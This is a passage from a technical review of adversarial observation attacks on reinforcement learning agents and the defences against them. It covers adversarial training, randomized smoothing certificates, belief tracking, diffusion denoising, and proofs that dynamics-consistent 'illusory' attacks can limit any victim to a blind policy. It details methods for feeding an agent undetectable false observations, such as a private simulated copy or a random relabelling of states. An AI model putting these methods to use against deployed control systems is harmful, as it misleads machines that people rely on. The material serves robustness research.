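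The simplest form of adversarial training shows the agent some false observations while it learns. Zhang and colleagues found that this could greatly reduce an agent's performance. After they attacked a simulated humanoid robot on half of its training steps, it earned a reward of only 234 without an attack, compared with 5,271 for an ordinary agent. SA-PPO earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks.

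ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trains the attacker as well. The aim is to find a victim π that maximises the return left by the worst permitted attacker ν:

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν),

where J is the victim's expected return. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the victim fixed and train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker observes the true state *s*, its action is to choose an observation *o* from B(*s*), and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.
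2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the victim on the observations that this attacker shows.

Any fixed victim has a worst-case attacker, but reinforcement learning may not find it. Liang and colleagues point out in the WocaR paper that when it doesn't, the victim's measured return is too optimistic. They also estimate that training an attacker doubles the computation and experience needed.

When WocaR appeared, PA-ATLA, a variant of ATLA with a stronger attacker, had the best results on many simulated robots. On a two-legged robot called Walker, WocaR earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack and used about half as many training samples. The PA-ATLA robot had learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues say may be a sign that it overfitted to one attacker.

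Alternation has another weakness, which is that each side trains against the latest version of the other. The victim may forget how to handle an earlier attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, instead look for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain more than a small amount δ by changing its own. For the victim this means

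J(π, ν′) ≥ J(π, ν) − δ for every permitted attacker ν′.

The GRAD method targets temporally coupled attacks, whose errors can change only gradually. In the GRAD paper's experiments on simulated robots, it was more robust than earlier methods, including against attacks without the coupling limit. The inequality holds only if training comes close to an equilibrium. Training a new attacker against the finished victim can show that the original training didn't come close, but can't prove that it did.

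PROTECTED, from *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024), prepares the victim for attackers that may be weaker than the worst case. For example, an attacker that has to get past a well-protected sensor may manage only occasional or mild interference. Against such an attacker, a victim trained only for the worst case could give up return unnecessarily.

Before deployment, PROTECTED builds a finite set Π of non-dominated policies, meaning that no alternative does at least as well against every attacker and better against some. During deployment it adapts its choice among them. The standard measure for this kind of adaptation is regret. Over K episodes with attackers ν₁, …, ν_K, it is

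max over π in Π of Σₖ J(π, νₖ) − Σₖ J(πₖ, νₖ),

where πₖ is the policy used in episode *k*. Low regret means that the victim did nearly as well as the best single policy in its set. If every policy in the set fails against some attack, regret can be zero while the return is terrible. The victim also needs some signal of how well each policy is doing, which Franzmeyer and colleagues assume it doesn't have.

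### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee for the whole episode

Zhang and colleagues could certify individual actions but considered it impossible to certify the return in most tasks, because the dynamics are too complex. A year later, in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) showed how to certify the return without analysing the dynamics. At each step, the victim adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation and passes the result to its policy. The victim also trains with noise so that it learns to act well despite the noise.

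The permitted set is different here, because B limits the total error over the episode. If *e*ₜ is the attacker's change to the observation at step *t*, then

√(‖*e*₁‖² + ‖*e*₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker can spend all of this on one critical moment or spread it out. Suppose that, without an attack, the smoothed victim reaches a certain return with probability *p*. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any permitted attack it still does so with probability at least

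Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For *p* = 95%, the guaranteed probability falls quickly as B grows:

| B/σ | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |

More noise slows this decline but makes the task harder, which lowers *p*. Longer episodes also need more noise. An attacker who moves each CartPole observation by 0.05 for 500 steps uses a total B of 0.05 × √500, or about 1.12. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.12, including on the pole's angle. The 12-degree limit on that angle is 0.21 radians, so the noise would hide the angle.

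Unlike an attacker who alters a single image, one who observes the earlier noise and actions can adapt later changes to them, so the victim's noisy observations no longer follow a simple shifted bell curve. Kumar and colleagues extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also limits what a detector can achieve, to such adaptive attackers. They prove that no adaptive attack is worse than one that uses the whole budget on one number in the first observation. The proof makes no assumption about how the observations follow one another, so it also covers dynamics-consistent attacks whose total error stays within B.

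Kumar and colleagues certify an average return in CartPole by applying the bound to the probability of surviving at least one step, at least two steps and so on up to the step limit, then adding the results. They estimated these probabilities without an attack from 10,000 episodes. In CartPole and Pong, the certified minimum for the smoothed agent was higher than the average return of an undefended agent under an actual attack. But the Pong test ended after a single point, and they report that the certificates don't scale to a full game.

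*CROP* (2021) derives several certificates from local and global smoothing. Local smoothing is applied to each state separately, and can certify the action taken there and give an absolute lower bound on the return. Global smoothing adds noise along the whole trajectory and treats the return as a function of that noise, which gives a bound on either the average return or a chosen percentile. The bound on the average is usually loose because it depends on a coarse estimate of how quickly the return can change with the observations.

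### Belief tracking and denoising

None of the defences so far requires the victim to compare its current observation with earlier ones, though some ATLA and smoothed agents do have a memory. Sun and Zheng argue that smoothness penalties are too cautious because they ignore how successive states are related. Their pessimistic Q-learning tracks a belief M, the set of true states that could explain everything the victim has observed and done. A November 2026 study, described below, writes each step as follows:

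1. Keep the states within B of the new observation: M′ₜ = Mₜ ∩ B(*o*ₜ).
2. Choose the action with the best worst case among them: *a*ₜ = argmaxₐ min over *m* in M′ₜ of Q(*m*, *a*).
3. Move the remaining states forward through the dynamics: Mₜ₊₁ = { *s′* : *p*(*s′* | *m*, *a*ₜ) > 0 for some *m* in M′ₜ }.

Suppose a robot moves one metre to the right at each step and B is one metre. If it observes itself at 5, it must be between 4 and 6, and after moving it must be between 5 and 7. If it now observes itself at 7.5, it must be between 6.5 and 8.5, so only the range from 6.5 to 7 remains. But if the second observation fits the motion exactly, at 6, it doesn't narrow the belief, which stays at 5 to 7.

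As long as the attacker stays within B, the true state never leaves the set. Sun and Zheng also bound what pessimism costs in a simpler version, which uses the whole ball around the observation as its belief. In the long run, the gap between its values and the best unattacked ones is at most

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · 2Bγ [*l*ᵣ + *l*ₚ |S| R_max/(1 − γ)],

where *l*ᵣ and *l*ₚ limit how quickly rewards and transition probabilities change from state to state, and |S| is the number of states. The factor 2B appears because the worst state that the victim considers can be up to 2B from the true one. The bound grows in proportion to B, but it is very loose, since the first factor alone is 19,900 when γ = 0.99.

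An exact belief is impractical in large environments, so the BP-DQN version uses a recurrent neural network to propose a set of possible true states from the history. On a continuous map with gold and a bomb, with B = 0.5, it scored 176 under a gradient attack, compared with −53 for an ordinary DQN agent. The worst-case rule alone scored −71 and the belief alone scored 46, so the method needed both parts.

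DP-DQN is the version for images. Because independent pixel changes rarely produce a valid game image, Sun and Zheng train a diffusion model on clean images. The victim adds a little noise to each observation, runs the model's denoising steps to produce several cleaned-up images, and applies the worst-case rule to them. In Pong with B = 15/255, DP-DQN scored 19.3 under the strongest attack and SA-DQN scored −20, although Sun and Zheng had trained DP-DQN for a budget of only 1/255. Denoising provided most of this protection, since it scored 18.8 without the worst-case rule. DP-DQN cleans each observation without consulting earlier ones, so it has nothing to correct in a false image that the game could really display.

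DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor) also removes perturbations with a diffusion model, but it predicts the true state from the history and works on measurements such as positions and speeds. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as robust to random noise and to two norm-bounded attacks, one that maximises the change in action and one that minimises the Q-value. The user has to set the number of denoising steps for each type and scale of noise. When the observations also contained an unknown constant offset, DMBP worked poorly without a true starting state, so the paper adds a forecasting step to estimate and remove the offset first.

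### Where the protection of pessimistic Q-learning comes from

Pessimistic Q-learning uses worst-case reasoning both when it learns the Q-function and when it chooses an action. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests which of the two protects the agent. This matters because a robust Q-function would let the deployed agent skip the slow worst-case search.

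Training moves a Q-function towards a target value, which is ordinarily *r* + γ max over *a′* of Q(*s′*, *a′*). The pessimistic target is *r* + γ max over *a′* of min over *m* of Q(*m*, *a′*), where *m* runs over the states in the belief that lie within B of the true next state. Venkatesh and colleagues trained one Q-function with each target. For both, they collected experience under attack using the worst-case rule. They then tested each Q-function with both the greedy rule and the worst-case rule.

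The first test used a grid of 25 cells, where the agent lost 1 point per step, gained 10 for reaching gold and lost 10 for hitting a bomb. The attacker could tell the agent that it was in any cell adjacent to its true one. Episodes stopped after 1,000 steps, so an agent that wandered until the end scored −1,000. The table gives averages over 500 training runs. "Own attackers" are three attackers trained against that combination of target and rule. "Worst case" is the lowest return in each run across 21 trained attackers and the case with no attack.

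| Training | Rule at test time | No attack | Own attackers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic target | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic target | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Ordinary target, attacked data | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Ordinary target, attacked data | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |

The rule for choosing actions at test time had the largest effect on the worst-case measure. Switching from the greedy rule to the worst-case rule improved the result in 89.6% of runs with the pessimistic Q-function and 76.4% with the other Q-function. When both agents used the worst-case rule, the one trained with the pessimistic target did better in 65.4% of runs. Training on attacked data with the ordinary target did little better than standard Q-learning.

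But none of these agents performed well in absolute terms, and the worst-case rule did very badly without an attack. In 268 of the 500 runs, the full pessimistic method had its lowest return with no attacker present. Its belief usually still contained three or four cells, often including some next to the bomb, and about 70% of clean episodes ran to the step limit. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a budget of one cell is too large for such a small map.

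Whether attackers could observe the victim's belief also made a large difference. In 2024 Sun and Zheng had left open whether an attacker could exploit this belief. In the new study, the full pessimistic method's return was −159 against attackers that couldn't observe the belief and −435 against attackers that could. The "own attackers" column uses these stronger attackers only for the worst-case rule, so it doesn't compare the two rules under the same conditions.

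The other two environments give clearer evidence for the test rule. On a continuous version of the grid with B = 0.25, under a search attack matched to each rule, the pessimistic Q-function had a return of 0.8 with the worst-case rule and −15.4 with the greedy rule. The other Q-function had returns of 1.9 and −17.0. Without an attack, all four combinations of Q-function and rule scored between about 3 and 5. These figures come from only five training runs, but the worst-case rule scored higher in every one.

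In CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues applied the worst-case rule to an ordinary agent without retraining it. They replaced the learned belief with a box of possible states, calculated from the simulator's equations, that must contain the true state if the attacker stays within B. With B = 0.05 (an error of up to 2.9 degrees in the pole's angle), random noise cut the greedy agent's return from 500 to 291, and a simple search attack cut it to 300. The same network scored 500 in both tests when it used the worst-case rule.

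Stronger attacks on the pole's sensors were more damaging. Under the worst of nine constant errors in the angle and angular velocity, the worst-case rule averaged 429 over five runs and the greedy rule averaged 179. In a smaller test with two runs, the worst-case rule scored 140 at B = 0.10 and 9 at B = 0.15, so the protection disappears at budgets not much larger than the main test's.

The worst-case rule took 34 times as long per decision as the greedy rule in CartPole, 6.8 times as long on the small grid and 2.3 times as long on the continuous one. Each decision in CartPole took 1.1 milliseconds, well within the simulator's 20-millisecond step. A finer search of the belief would take longer.

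Every attack in the study stays within the permitted ball. Venkatesh and colleagues exclude attacks that leave the ball from their threat model, giving the diffusion attack SHIFT as an example, and state that their tables provide no evidence about such attacks. Sun and Zheng are also co-authors of the paper that introduced SHIFT.

### Permitted sets and guarantees compared

| Method | Permitted set | Victim's use of history | Guarantee |
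|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, SA-PPO | Ball around the true state | None needed | Loose bound on lost return; some certified actions |
| WocaR | Ball around the true state | None needed | Worst-case value in theory; a network estimates it in practice |
| CAR-DQN | Ball in which the best action never changes | None needed | The best unattacked policy is also the most robust |
| ATLA | Ball around the true state | Optional memory | None |
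| GRAD | Ball, plus a limit on how fast the error changes | Optional memory | Near-worst-case return, if training reaches an approximate equilibrium |
| PROTECTED | Ball, with attackers that may be weaker than the worst case | Adapts during deployment | At best, low regret relative to its own set of policies |
| Policy smoothing | Total error over the episode at most B | Optional memory | Minimum probability of reaching a given return |
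| CROP | Bounded changes to observations | None needed | Certified actions and lower bounds on return |
| Pessimistic Q-learning, BP-DQN | Ball around the true state | Belief about the true state | An exact belief contains the true state; loose bound on lost return in a simpler version |
| DP-DQN | Pixel changes that denoising can remove | None | None |
| DMBP | Noise of a known type and scale | Predicts the true state | None |

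## Why the defences should fail, premise by premise

Four premises make up the case that these defences fail against dynamics-consistent attacks:

1. Guarantees cover only observations within B of the true state.
2. Acting alike in nearby states doesn't help when the false observation is a real state that calls for a different action.
3. Defences that use history work by removing inconsistencies, and a consistent sequence contains none.
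4. Some attacks defeat every policy.

Each premise faces a serious objection, and for small budgets some of the objections succeed.

### Guarantees stop at distance B

The bound on lost return that Zhang and colleagues proved takes its maximum over observations in B(*s*), so it puts no limit on the harm that an observation outside that set can do. The smoothing certificate of Kumar and colleagues applies at any distance, but it quickly becomes worthless as the error grows. In the mirrored CartPole episode, the total error reaches about 2.3 in the simulator's own units by the time the real pole falls, mostly in the angular velocity. Even with a σ of 0.2, enough noise to hide the pole's angle, B/σ would be about 11 and the guaranteed probability practically zero.

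A defence without a guarantee may still work, because a policy may behave well far outside the region where anyone has proved anything about it. Only tests can show whether it does.

Nor does consistency take an attack outside the guarantees. Franzmeyer and colleagues hold their trained illusory attacks to the same B as the norm-bounded attacks, to keep the comparison fair. Each of these illusory attacks is therefore also a norm-bounded attack, and every guarantee for that B applies to it. If N is the set of all attackers that stay within B, and C is the set of those that are consistent as well, then

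min over ν in C of J(π, ν) ≥ min over ν in N of J(π, ν)

for every policy π, because C is part of N. At the same budget, the best consistent attack can't do more harm than the best norm-bounded one.

A consistent attack, meaning one that follows the dynamics, can go unnoticed even when its changes are large, so it can use a budget for which nobody has a useful guarantee. The first premise is therefore correct about attacks that use budgets that large, but not about consistent attacks in general.

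### A false observation can be a real state

Smoothness penalties are based on the assumption that a small change in the input shouldn't change the agent's action. This is reasonable for pixel noise, since a noisy image of Pong still shows the ball in the same position. But a false observation may show a different state of the task, in which a different action is correct. A pole leaning 3 degrees left and one leaning 3 degrees right differ by only 6 degrees but need opposite pushes. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the attacker can't change which action is best.

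The three-state example of Zhang and colleagues shows the problem without any neural network. Without an attack, the best policy takes action 2 in state S₁ and action 1 in S₂ and S₃. The attacker shows the victim S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃. The victim then takes the wrong action in every state, although its policy is right for each state it observes.

The obvious reply is to widen the radius until it covers both states. The two-state task of Franzmeyer and colleagues shows what this costs. In that task, where X has probability 1/3 and Y has 2/3, a trusting victim earns 1 without an attack, 0 when the attacker always lies, and 1/6 under the perfect illusion. If no reward is negative, these figures determine the rewards:

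- A wrong action earns 0, because the victim earns nothing when the attacker always lies.
- The right action in Y earns 1/2. Under the perfect illusion the victim acts correctly only in the half of Y episodes that the attacker reports truthfully. These are a third of all episodes, and they produce the whole return of 1/6.
- The right action in X earns 2, since (1/3) · 2 + (2/3) · (1/2) = 1.

A policy that has to act alike in X and Y can't use its observation, so its best choice is to always take the action for X. This earns an average of (1/3) · 2 = 2/3 whatever the attacker does. The wider radius raises the guaranteed return from 0 to 2/3 but lowers the clean return from 1 to 2/3. If the always-lying attacker is present in a fraction *f* of episodes, a trusting victim averages 1 − *f*, so the wider radius gives a higher average return only when *f* is above 1/3.

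In a continuous task, a strict version of the requirement would force the policy to act the same way in every state. Suppose a policy had to act identically at any two pole angles within 1 degree of each other. It would act the same at 0 and 1 degrees, the same at 1 and 2 degrees, and so on through every angle.

Smoothness penalties avoid this by discouraging differences without forbidding them. But the theorem behind them is informative only for differences below about 0.005 between observations B apart, when γ = 0.99. A policy that smooth needs at least 200 steps of size B to change from certainly pushing left to certainly pushing right. If B is 0.05 radians and the policy relies on the angle, that is 10 radians, but an episode allows the pole a range of only 0.42. Useful CartPole policies are much less smooth than this, so any robustness they have doesn't come from the theorem.

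Sun and Zheng's worst-case rule doesn't require identical actions, but it ranks both actions equally in the two-state task. The action for each state earns nothing in the other, so both actions have a worst case of 0. Because the rule ignores how likely each state is, an agent following it may take the action for Y, which earns only 1/3 on average. Sun and Zheng mention maximising the average over the possible states as an alternative that balances robustness and efficiency differently. With the right probabilities, this would select the action for X here. Venkatesh and colleagues defend the worst case by arguing that averaging mixes a dangerous state with harmless ones, while the attacker is free to exploit the dangerous one.

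### A consistent history gives nothing to correct

A belief tracker rules out possible true states that don't fit the victim's history, so a mismatch between successive observations helps it. If the attacker exceeds the B that the tracker assumes, a mismatch can also reveal the attack, because eventually no state may fit.

An exactly consistent attack never produces that warning. The first false observation *o*₀ is always in the ball around itself, so it is in the belief. If *o*ₜ is in the belief, then *o*ₜ₊₁ is a possible next state. It also lies in the ball around itself, so it is in the next belief. By induction, the belief always contains the current false observation, so it is never empty.

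Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which moves one metre per step and assumes a B of one metre, is really at 20 while the attacker makes it observe positions 5, 6 and then 7. Its belief runs from 4 to 6, then from 5 to 7, then from 6 to 8. Each observation is consistent with the one before, and the belief never includes the robot's true position. In the version by Venkatesh and colleagues, the agent trusts its observation if no state fits, but the illusion would never trigger this fallback.

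Diffusion-based cleaning has a similar weakness, since a false but valid image contains nothing to clean.

All of this assumes that the attacker exceeds the budget B. An attacker who stays within a small budget reveals the true state to within B at every step, even if the false observations are perfectly consistent with the dynamics. In an unstable task, the budget also limits how long the observations can stay exactly consistent. In CartPole, a starting gap of 0.01 radians between the real and false poles reaches a budget of 0.05 after about 21 steps. From then on, the attacker has to violate the mechanics to stay within the budget, and each violation gives the belief tracker evidence it can use. This fits Venkatesh and colleagues' finding that the worst-case rule kept a CartPole agent upright for all 500 steps at B = 0.05 against two simple attacks, although neither was designed to be consistent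 with the dynamics.

The third premise is thus wrong for small budgets and becomes more accurate as B grows. If B is so large that every observation is compatible with every state, observations rule out no states. The belief then contains every state the victim's actions could have led to and depends only on those actions, so a victim that applies the worst-case rule to it follows a blind policy.

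### An attack that makes every policy blind

A victim with perfect memory and unlimited computing power can do no better than a blind policy against one particular attacker. This attacker runs a private copy of the environment, whose start *o*₀ it draws from the usual starting distribution, independently of the real start *s*₀. It shows *o*₀ to the victim, then at each step feeds the victim's action into the copy and shows the victim the result. The real environment receives the same actions.

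Let *h*ₜ be the victim's record of observations and actions up to step *t*, and let its policy π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) use that record in any way, with or without randomness. If *p*₀ is the starting distribution, the probability of a complete episode is

*p*₀(*s*₀) · *p*₀(*o*₀) · Πₜ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) · *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) · *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The real states appear only in the factors for the real start and transitions. Summing over all real states leaves the probability of a clean episode, so the attack is a perfect illusion.

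The same formula limits the return. The victim and the private copy together generate a sequence of actions **a** = (*a*₀, *a*₁, …) with some probability *q*(**a**), and no real state influences that probability. Given the sequence, the real environment evolves exactly as if the victim had written its actions down before the episode. Let G(**a**) be the expected return of the fixed plan **a**. Then the victim's return is

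J = Σ *q*(**a**) G(**a**) ≤ max over **a** of G(**a**),

where the sum runs over all sequences, because an average can't exceed its largest term. The right side is the return of the best blind policy.

Knowing the attacker's method doesn't help the victim, since the argument holds for every π. The best blind policy earns the same return against every attacker because it ignores its observations. That return is therefore the most any policy can guarantee against attackers with this much control.

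A blank screen would impose the same limit, but a victim can recognise a blank screen. It could therefore act normally in clean episodes and switch to a fixed plan, or stop, when the screen goes blank. With the private copy, the victim receives no sign of when to switch, so any protection it adopts also changes its behaviour in clean episodes.

### The conditions behind the bound

The argument needs several conditions, and some matter only for avoiding detection:

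- The attacker controls every observation. If it can't alter one informative sensor, the victim's actions can depend on the real state through that sensor.
- There is no budget. A limit on the distance between *o*ₜ and *s*ₜ would make the false observation informative about the true state.
- The victim doesn't receive its rewards during the episode, or they reveal nothing, as in CartPole while the pole is up. An attacker who can also falsify rewards could take those from the private copy too.
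- The private copy is exact. With an inexact copy the victim still learns nothing about the real state, so the limit on its return stands, but it may notice the attack.

An exact illusion in CartPole also has to begin with the first observation, because CartPole has no randomness after the start. If the attacker takes over at step 50 and continues consistently from the true state, its private copy goes through the same states as the real one, so the victim still sees true observations. To deceive the victim, the attacker has to jump to another state, and a one-step check can detect the jump. In an environment with continuing randomness, the attacker could start later and let the two copies drift apart.

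A victim that is still acting knows that the episode hasn't ended, which tells it something about the real pole. This doesn't raise the limit, because the later actions in a fixed plan also take effect only if the episode lasts that long. If the private episode ends first, the attacker has to keep showing the victim observations, and the victim may become suspicious then.

The bound can be severe. In CartPole, the best fixed plan lasts roughly 40 steps out of 500, according to the simulator's equations for small angles. One plan can't balance both a pole that starts leaning left and one that starts leaning right, and the pole's instability magnifies each error. The same calculation gives about 31 steps for the mirrored attack, for which Franzmeyer and colleagues measured 30.

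### The two-state task under four conditions

In the two-state task, the private copy amounts to reporting X with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3, regardless of the true state. Let *q* be the overall probability that the victim takes the action for X. Its expected return is

*q* · (1/3) · 2 + (1 − *q*) · (2/3) · (1/2) = 1/3 + *q*/3,

which is at most 2/3. No policy can guarantee more than this, and always taking the action for X does guarantee it.

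The table compares this attack with the two that Franzmeyer and colleagues describe. The figures follow from the rewards worked out above.

| Victim's policy | No attack | Independent report | Perfect illusion from the paper | Always the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 1 | 4/9 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Trust X, toss a coin on Y | 5/6 | 5/9 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Always take the action for X | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
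| Assume the observation is wrong | 0 | 5/9 | 5/6 | 1 |

The paper's illusion does more damage to a trusting victim than the independent report does, but it also reveals more about the true state. Whenever this attacker reports X, the true state is Y. When it reports Y, both states are equally likely, and the action for X has the higher expected reward. A victim that knows it faces this attacker can therefore earn 5/6, more than the blind policy. Only the independent report limits every policy to 2/3.

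An attack can thus be undetectable and still informative about the real state. In the mirrored CartPole episode, an extreme case, a victim that knew about the mirroring could reverse the signs of the first observation to recover the real start, follow the real pole with its own simulator, and balance it for the full 500 steps. But a mirrored episode looks exactly like a clean one, so the victim can't tell when to do this.

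### When a fixed plan is enough

In some tasks, no observation attack lowers the victim's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a small graph to prove that perfect illusory attacks can exist. The victim starts at node 1 or node 2 with equal probability and has to reach node 3 within two moves. It can go straight there from node 1, but from node 2 it has to pass through node 1. Arriving at node 4 ends the episode with no reward. An attacker who swaps the labels 1 and 2 produces a perfect illusion, since both starts are equally likely.

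They then change the graph so that a victim can move up and then right regardless of what it observes, and they say that no perfect illusory attack exists in this case. An attacker could still show the victim an independent imaginary episode with exactly the clean distribution, but this would not harm a victim that follows the plan "up, right". This follows from the blind-policy bound, because the best fixed plan already earns the maximum possible return.

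This protects only an agent that follows the plan. Another policy might earn just as much in clean episodes by reacting to the node it observes, and an attacker could still mislead that policy. The ordinary training objective does not favour the blind plan if both earn the same, so training may produce a vulnerable agent even when the task permits complete robustness.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, test a milder case, where the attacker can interfere only in two regions near the edges of a 10 × 10 grid. The agent has 20 steps to cross the grid, which contains dangerous lava cells. The usual shortest route earns 3 without an attack, but a false report of the agent's position leads it into lava and reduces the return to −100. Their defence finds a route between the two regions, where the agent never has to rely on falsified observations,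 and still earns 3 under the strongest possible attack.

### Why computing the best defence is hard

Many policies fall between trusting observations fully and ignoring them. For a single known attacker, a theorem by Franzmeyer and colleagues reduces finding the best of these policies to the standard problem of solving a partially observable Markov decision process. The theorem constructs this process so that the victim can't distinguish it from the attacked environment.

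The construction treats the attacker as part of the environment. Each hidden state contains the whole history of true states, false observations and actions. At each step, the new process draws the next true state from the ordinary transition rule, draws the next false observation from the attacker's strategy, and adds both to the history. The victim receives only the latest false observation, but rewards still depend on the true states. Since the attacker's strategy is now a fixed rule for generating observations, ordinary methods for partially observable tasks apply.

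The hidden state can become enormous. On a grid with 25 cells and four actions, each step adds one of 25 × 25 × 4 = 2,500 combinations of true cell, reported cell and action, so ten steps allow about 10³⁴ histories. The hidden state is smaller if the attacker has little memory. For the private-copy attacker, it only has to include the current real and imaginary states, and the best response is a fixed plan. Even so, CartPole has 2⁵⁰⁰ full-length plans.

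Attacks on observations make a defence hard to compute, and size is only part of the reason. McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker facing a fixed victim can compute its best attack in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows at a manageable rate with the size of the task. The victim's problem of finding the best defence is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case almost certainly doesn't exist. It remains NP-hard even if the victim accepts a nearly optimal policy or considers only policies without memory. When McMahan and colleagues forbid attacks on observations but still allow attacks on states, actions and rewards, they can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time in many fully observed tasks.

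In their model, the false observations available to the attacker depend only on the current step. In a dynamics-consistent attack, each false observation must also fit the previous false observation and action. Adding both to the attacker's state would express this restriction and enlarge the attacker's problem by only a polynomial factor.

Approximate methods can also fail. Venkatesh and colleagues note that repeated updates with the pessimistic target may not converge, because a stable set of values may not exist.

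A solution for one attacker can also be dangerous when that attacker is absent. In the two-state task, the best response to the paper's illusion is to assume every observation is wrong, which earns 5/6 against that attacker but nothing in clean episodes.

### Attacks that the victim can't reverse

*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) also examines the difference between reversible and irreversible lies. It studies attacks during training, when the victim is still learning how its environment works. If the attacker always replaces a given transition rule with the same false one, a victim that knows about the attack can work out the true rule, so the paper proposes choosing the replacement at random.

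They illustrate it with two opponents, A and B. B sends drones to learn whether A has an unlimited air defence, which B initially considers 50% likely. If A has one, it tosses a coin to decide whether to use it against the drones. If A doesn't have one, it tosses a coin to decide whether to borrow one. The drones meet a defence half the time in either case, so B learns nothing about whether A has its own, even if B knows A's strategy exactly.

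In general, the true transition rule T comes from a finite set of *n* rules with known probabilities, and the attacker shows a rule T′ chosen at random in a way that may depend on T. The attacker tries to minimise the mutual information I(T; T′), which measures how much the shown rule reveals about the true one. Suppose that each rule has its own best policy, and that using any other policy costs more than *c*. The victim's expected loss R then satisfies

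R ≥ *c* · Pₑ,

where Pₑ is the probability that the best possible guess about T is wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower limit on that probability:

Pₑ ≥ [H(T) − I(T; T′) − 1] / log₂ *n*,

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits before the victim observes anything. With six equally likely rules and no information, the formula gives at least 61%, while the true error rate is 5/6, or 83%. With two equally likely rules it gives only 0, although a guess is wrong half the time, so for small sets it is better to work out Pₑ directly.

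Lu and colleagues calculate the loss for a task with three states, three actions and two equally likely transition rules. When the rule shown to the agent gives no information about the true one, the best available policy is optimal under neither rule. It loses 3.84, or 44.3% of the best value achievable without an attack.

They also describe an easy way to carry out the attack through observations. Before training, the attacker picks a random relabelling of the states and applies it to every observation. The observations remain fully consistent with one another, but they fit the relabelled environment, so the victim learns that environment instead of the true one. In the experiment, the victim can't detect this because it knows only that six transition rules are equally likely. A victim already trained in the clean environment would usually notice the wrong transitions, but not if the relabelling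 were a symmetry of the task, as when the attacker reverses all the signs in CartPole.

Another of their tests adds a constant error to CartPole observations during training. The error on each of the four numbers is either zero or 0.3 in size, and the victim isn't told which. An error of 0.3 radians makes an upright pole appear to lean by 17 degrees, well past the angle at which the episode should have ended. The attack relies on the victim not having learned the true environment, and it would not pass as a clean episode with a trained agent.

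Lu and colleagues contrast their method with the illusory attack, which limits how detectable an attack is at test time. During deployment, the private-copy attack both makes the false observations undetectable and removes all information about the real state. The word "invincible" in their title needs the same qualification as the blind-policy bound, because their result assumes that each transition rule calls for a different policy. If one policy were best under every rule, hiding the rule would not hurt the victim's performance.

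### How much a better method could recover

A wider radius, a better estimate of B or a decision rule that takes account of probabilities can reduce the gaps in guarantees, smoothness and the use of history, though this sometimes lowers clean return. No training method can get past the blind-policy bound while its conditions hold, because the bound comes from the problem rather than the method.

Both can contribute to the same loss. In the two-state task, an attacker who always lies cuts a trusting victim's return from 1 to 0. A better policy can recover 2/3 of that loss, but no policy can recover the remaining 1/3 against an attacker who can show anything. In CartPole, a better policy can recover much less. The mirrored attack reduces a trusting victim's return by about 470 steps, and without a budget no policy can guarantee more than roughly 40 steps, only about 10 more than the victim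 already gets.

The limit doesn't apply when the attack budget is small and enforced, and there is then plenty of room for better methods on the same CartPole task. It is therefore useful to ask how much true information reaches the victim during an attack. McMahan and colleagues concede that even an optimal defence may be useless against too powerful an attacker, and they recommend better detection to restrict what the attacker can do.

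## Tests of smoothing and adversarial training on control tasks

At small budgets, the limit on what any policy can guarantee does not rule out good defences. In 2023, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two existing defences, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, and concluded that such methods are "largely ineffective" against illusory attacks. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because the defended victims did badly under illusory attacks but no better under a norm-bounded attack that ignored the dynamics. Victims defended by smoothing also seem to have lost much of their return before any attack began.

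### Four tasks and two defences

The test used four simulated tasks: CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Pendulum, the victim applies a torque to hold a pendulum upright. In Hopper, it has to move a one-legged robot to the right, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged one. Franzmeyer and colleagues cut Hopper and HalfCheetah episodes to 300 steps to speed up training. Without an attack, undefended victims earned returns of 500 in CartPole, about −189 in Pendulum, 958 in Hopper and 2,595 in HalfCheetah.

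Each undefended victim trained for a million steps without an attacker and then stopped learning. The attackers then trained for four million steps. The results are averages over five random seeds with 200 episodes each. The two budgets, B = 0.05 and B = 0.2, apply to observations divided by their largest absolute value. Venkatesh and colleagues set their CartPole budget of 0.05 in the simulator's own units, so it is not equivalent to B = 0.05.

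Three attacks appear in the comparison:

- The SA-MDP attack takes its name from the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It is a norm-bounded attack that learns by trial and error which false observations within B do the most harm.
- The illusory attack learns in much the same way and obeys the same B, but it also pays a penalty whenever a false observation doesn't follow from the one before.
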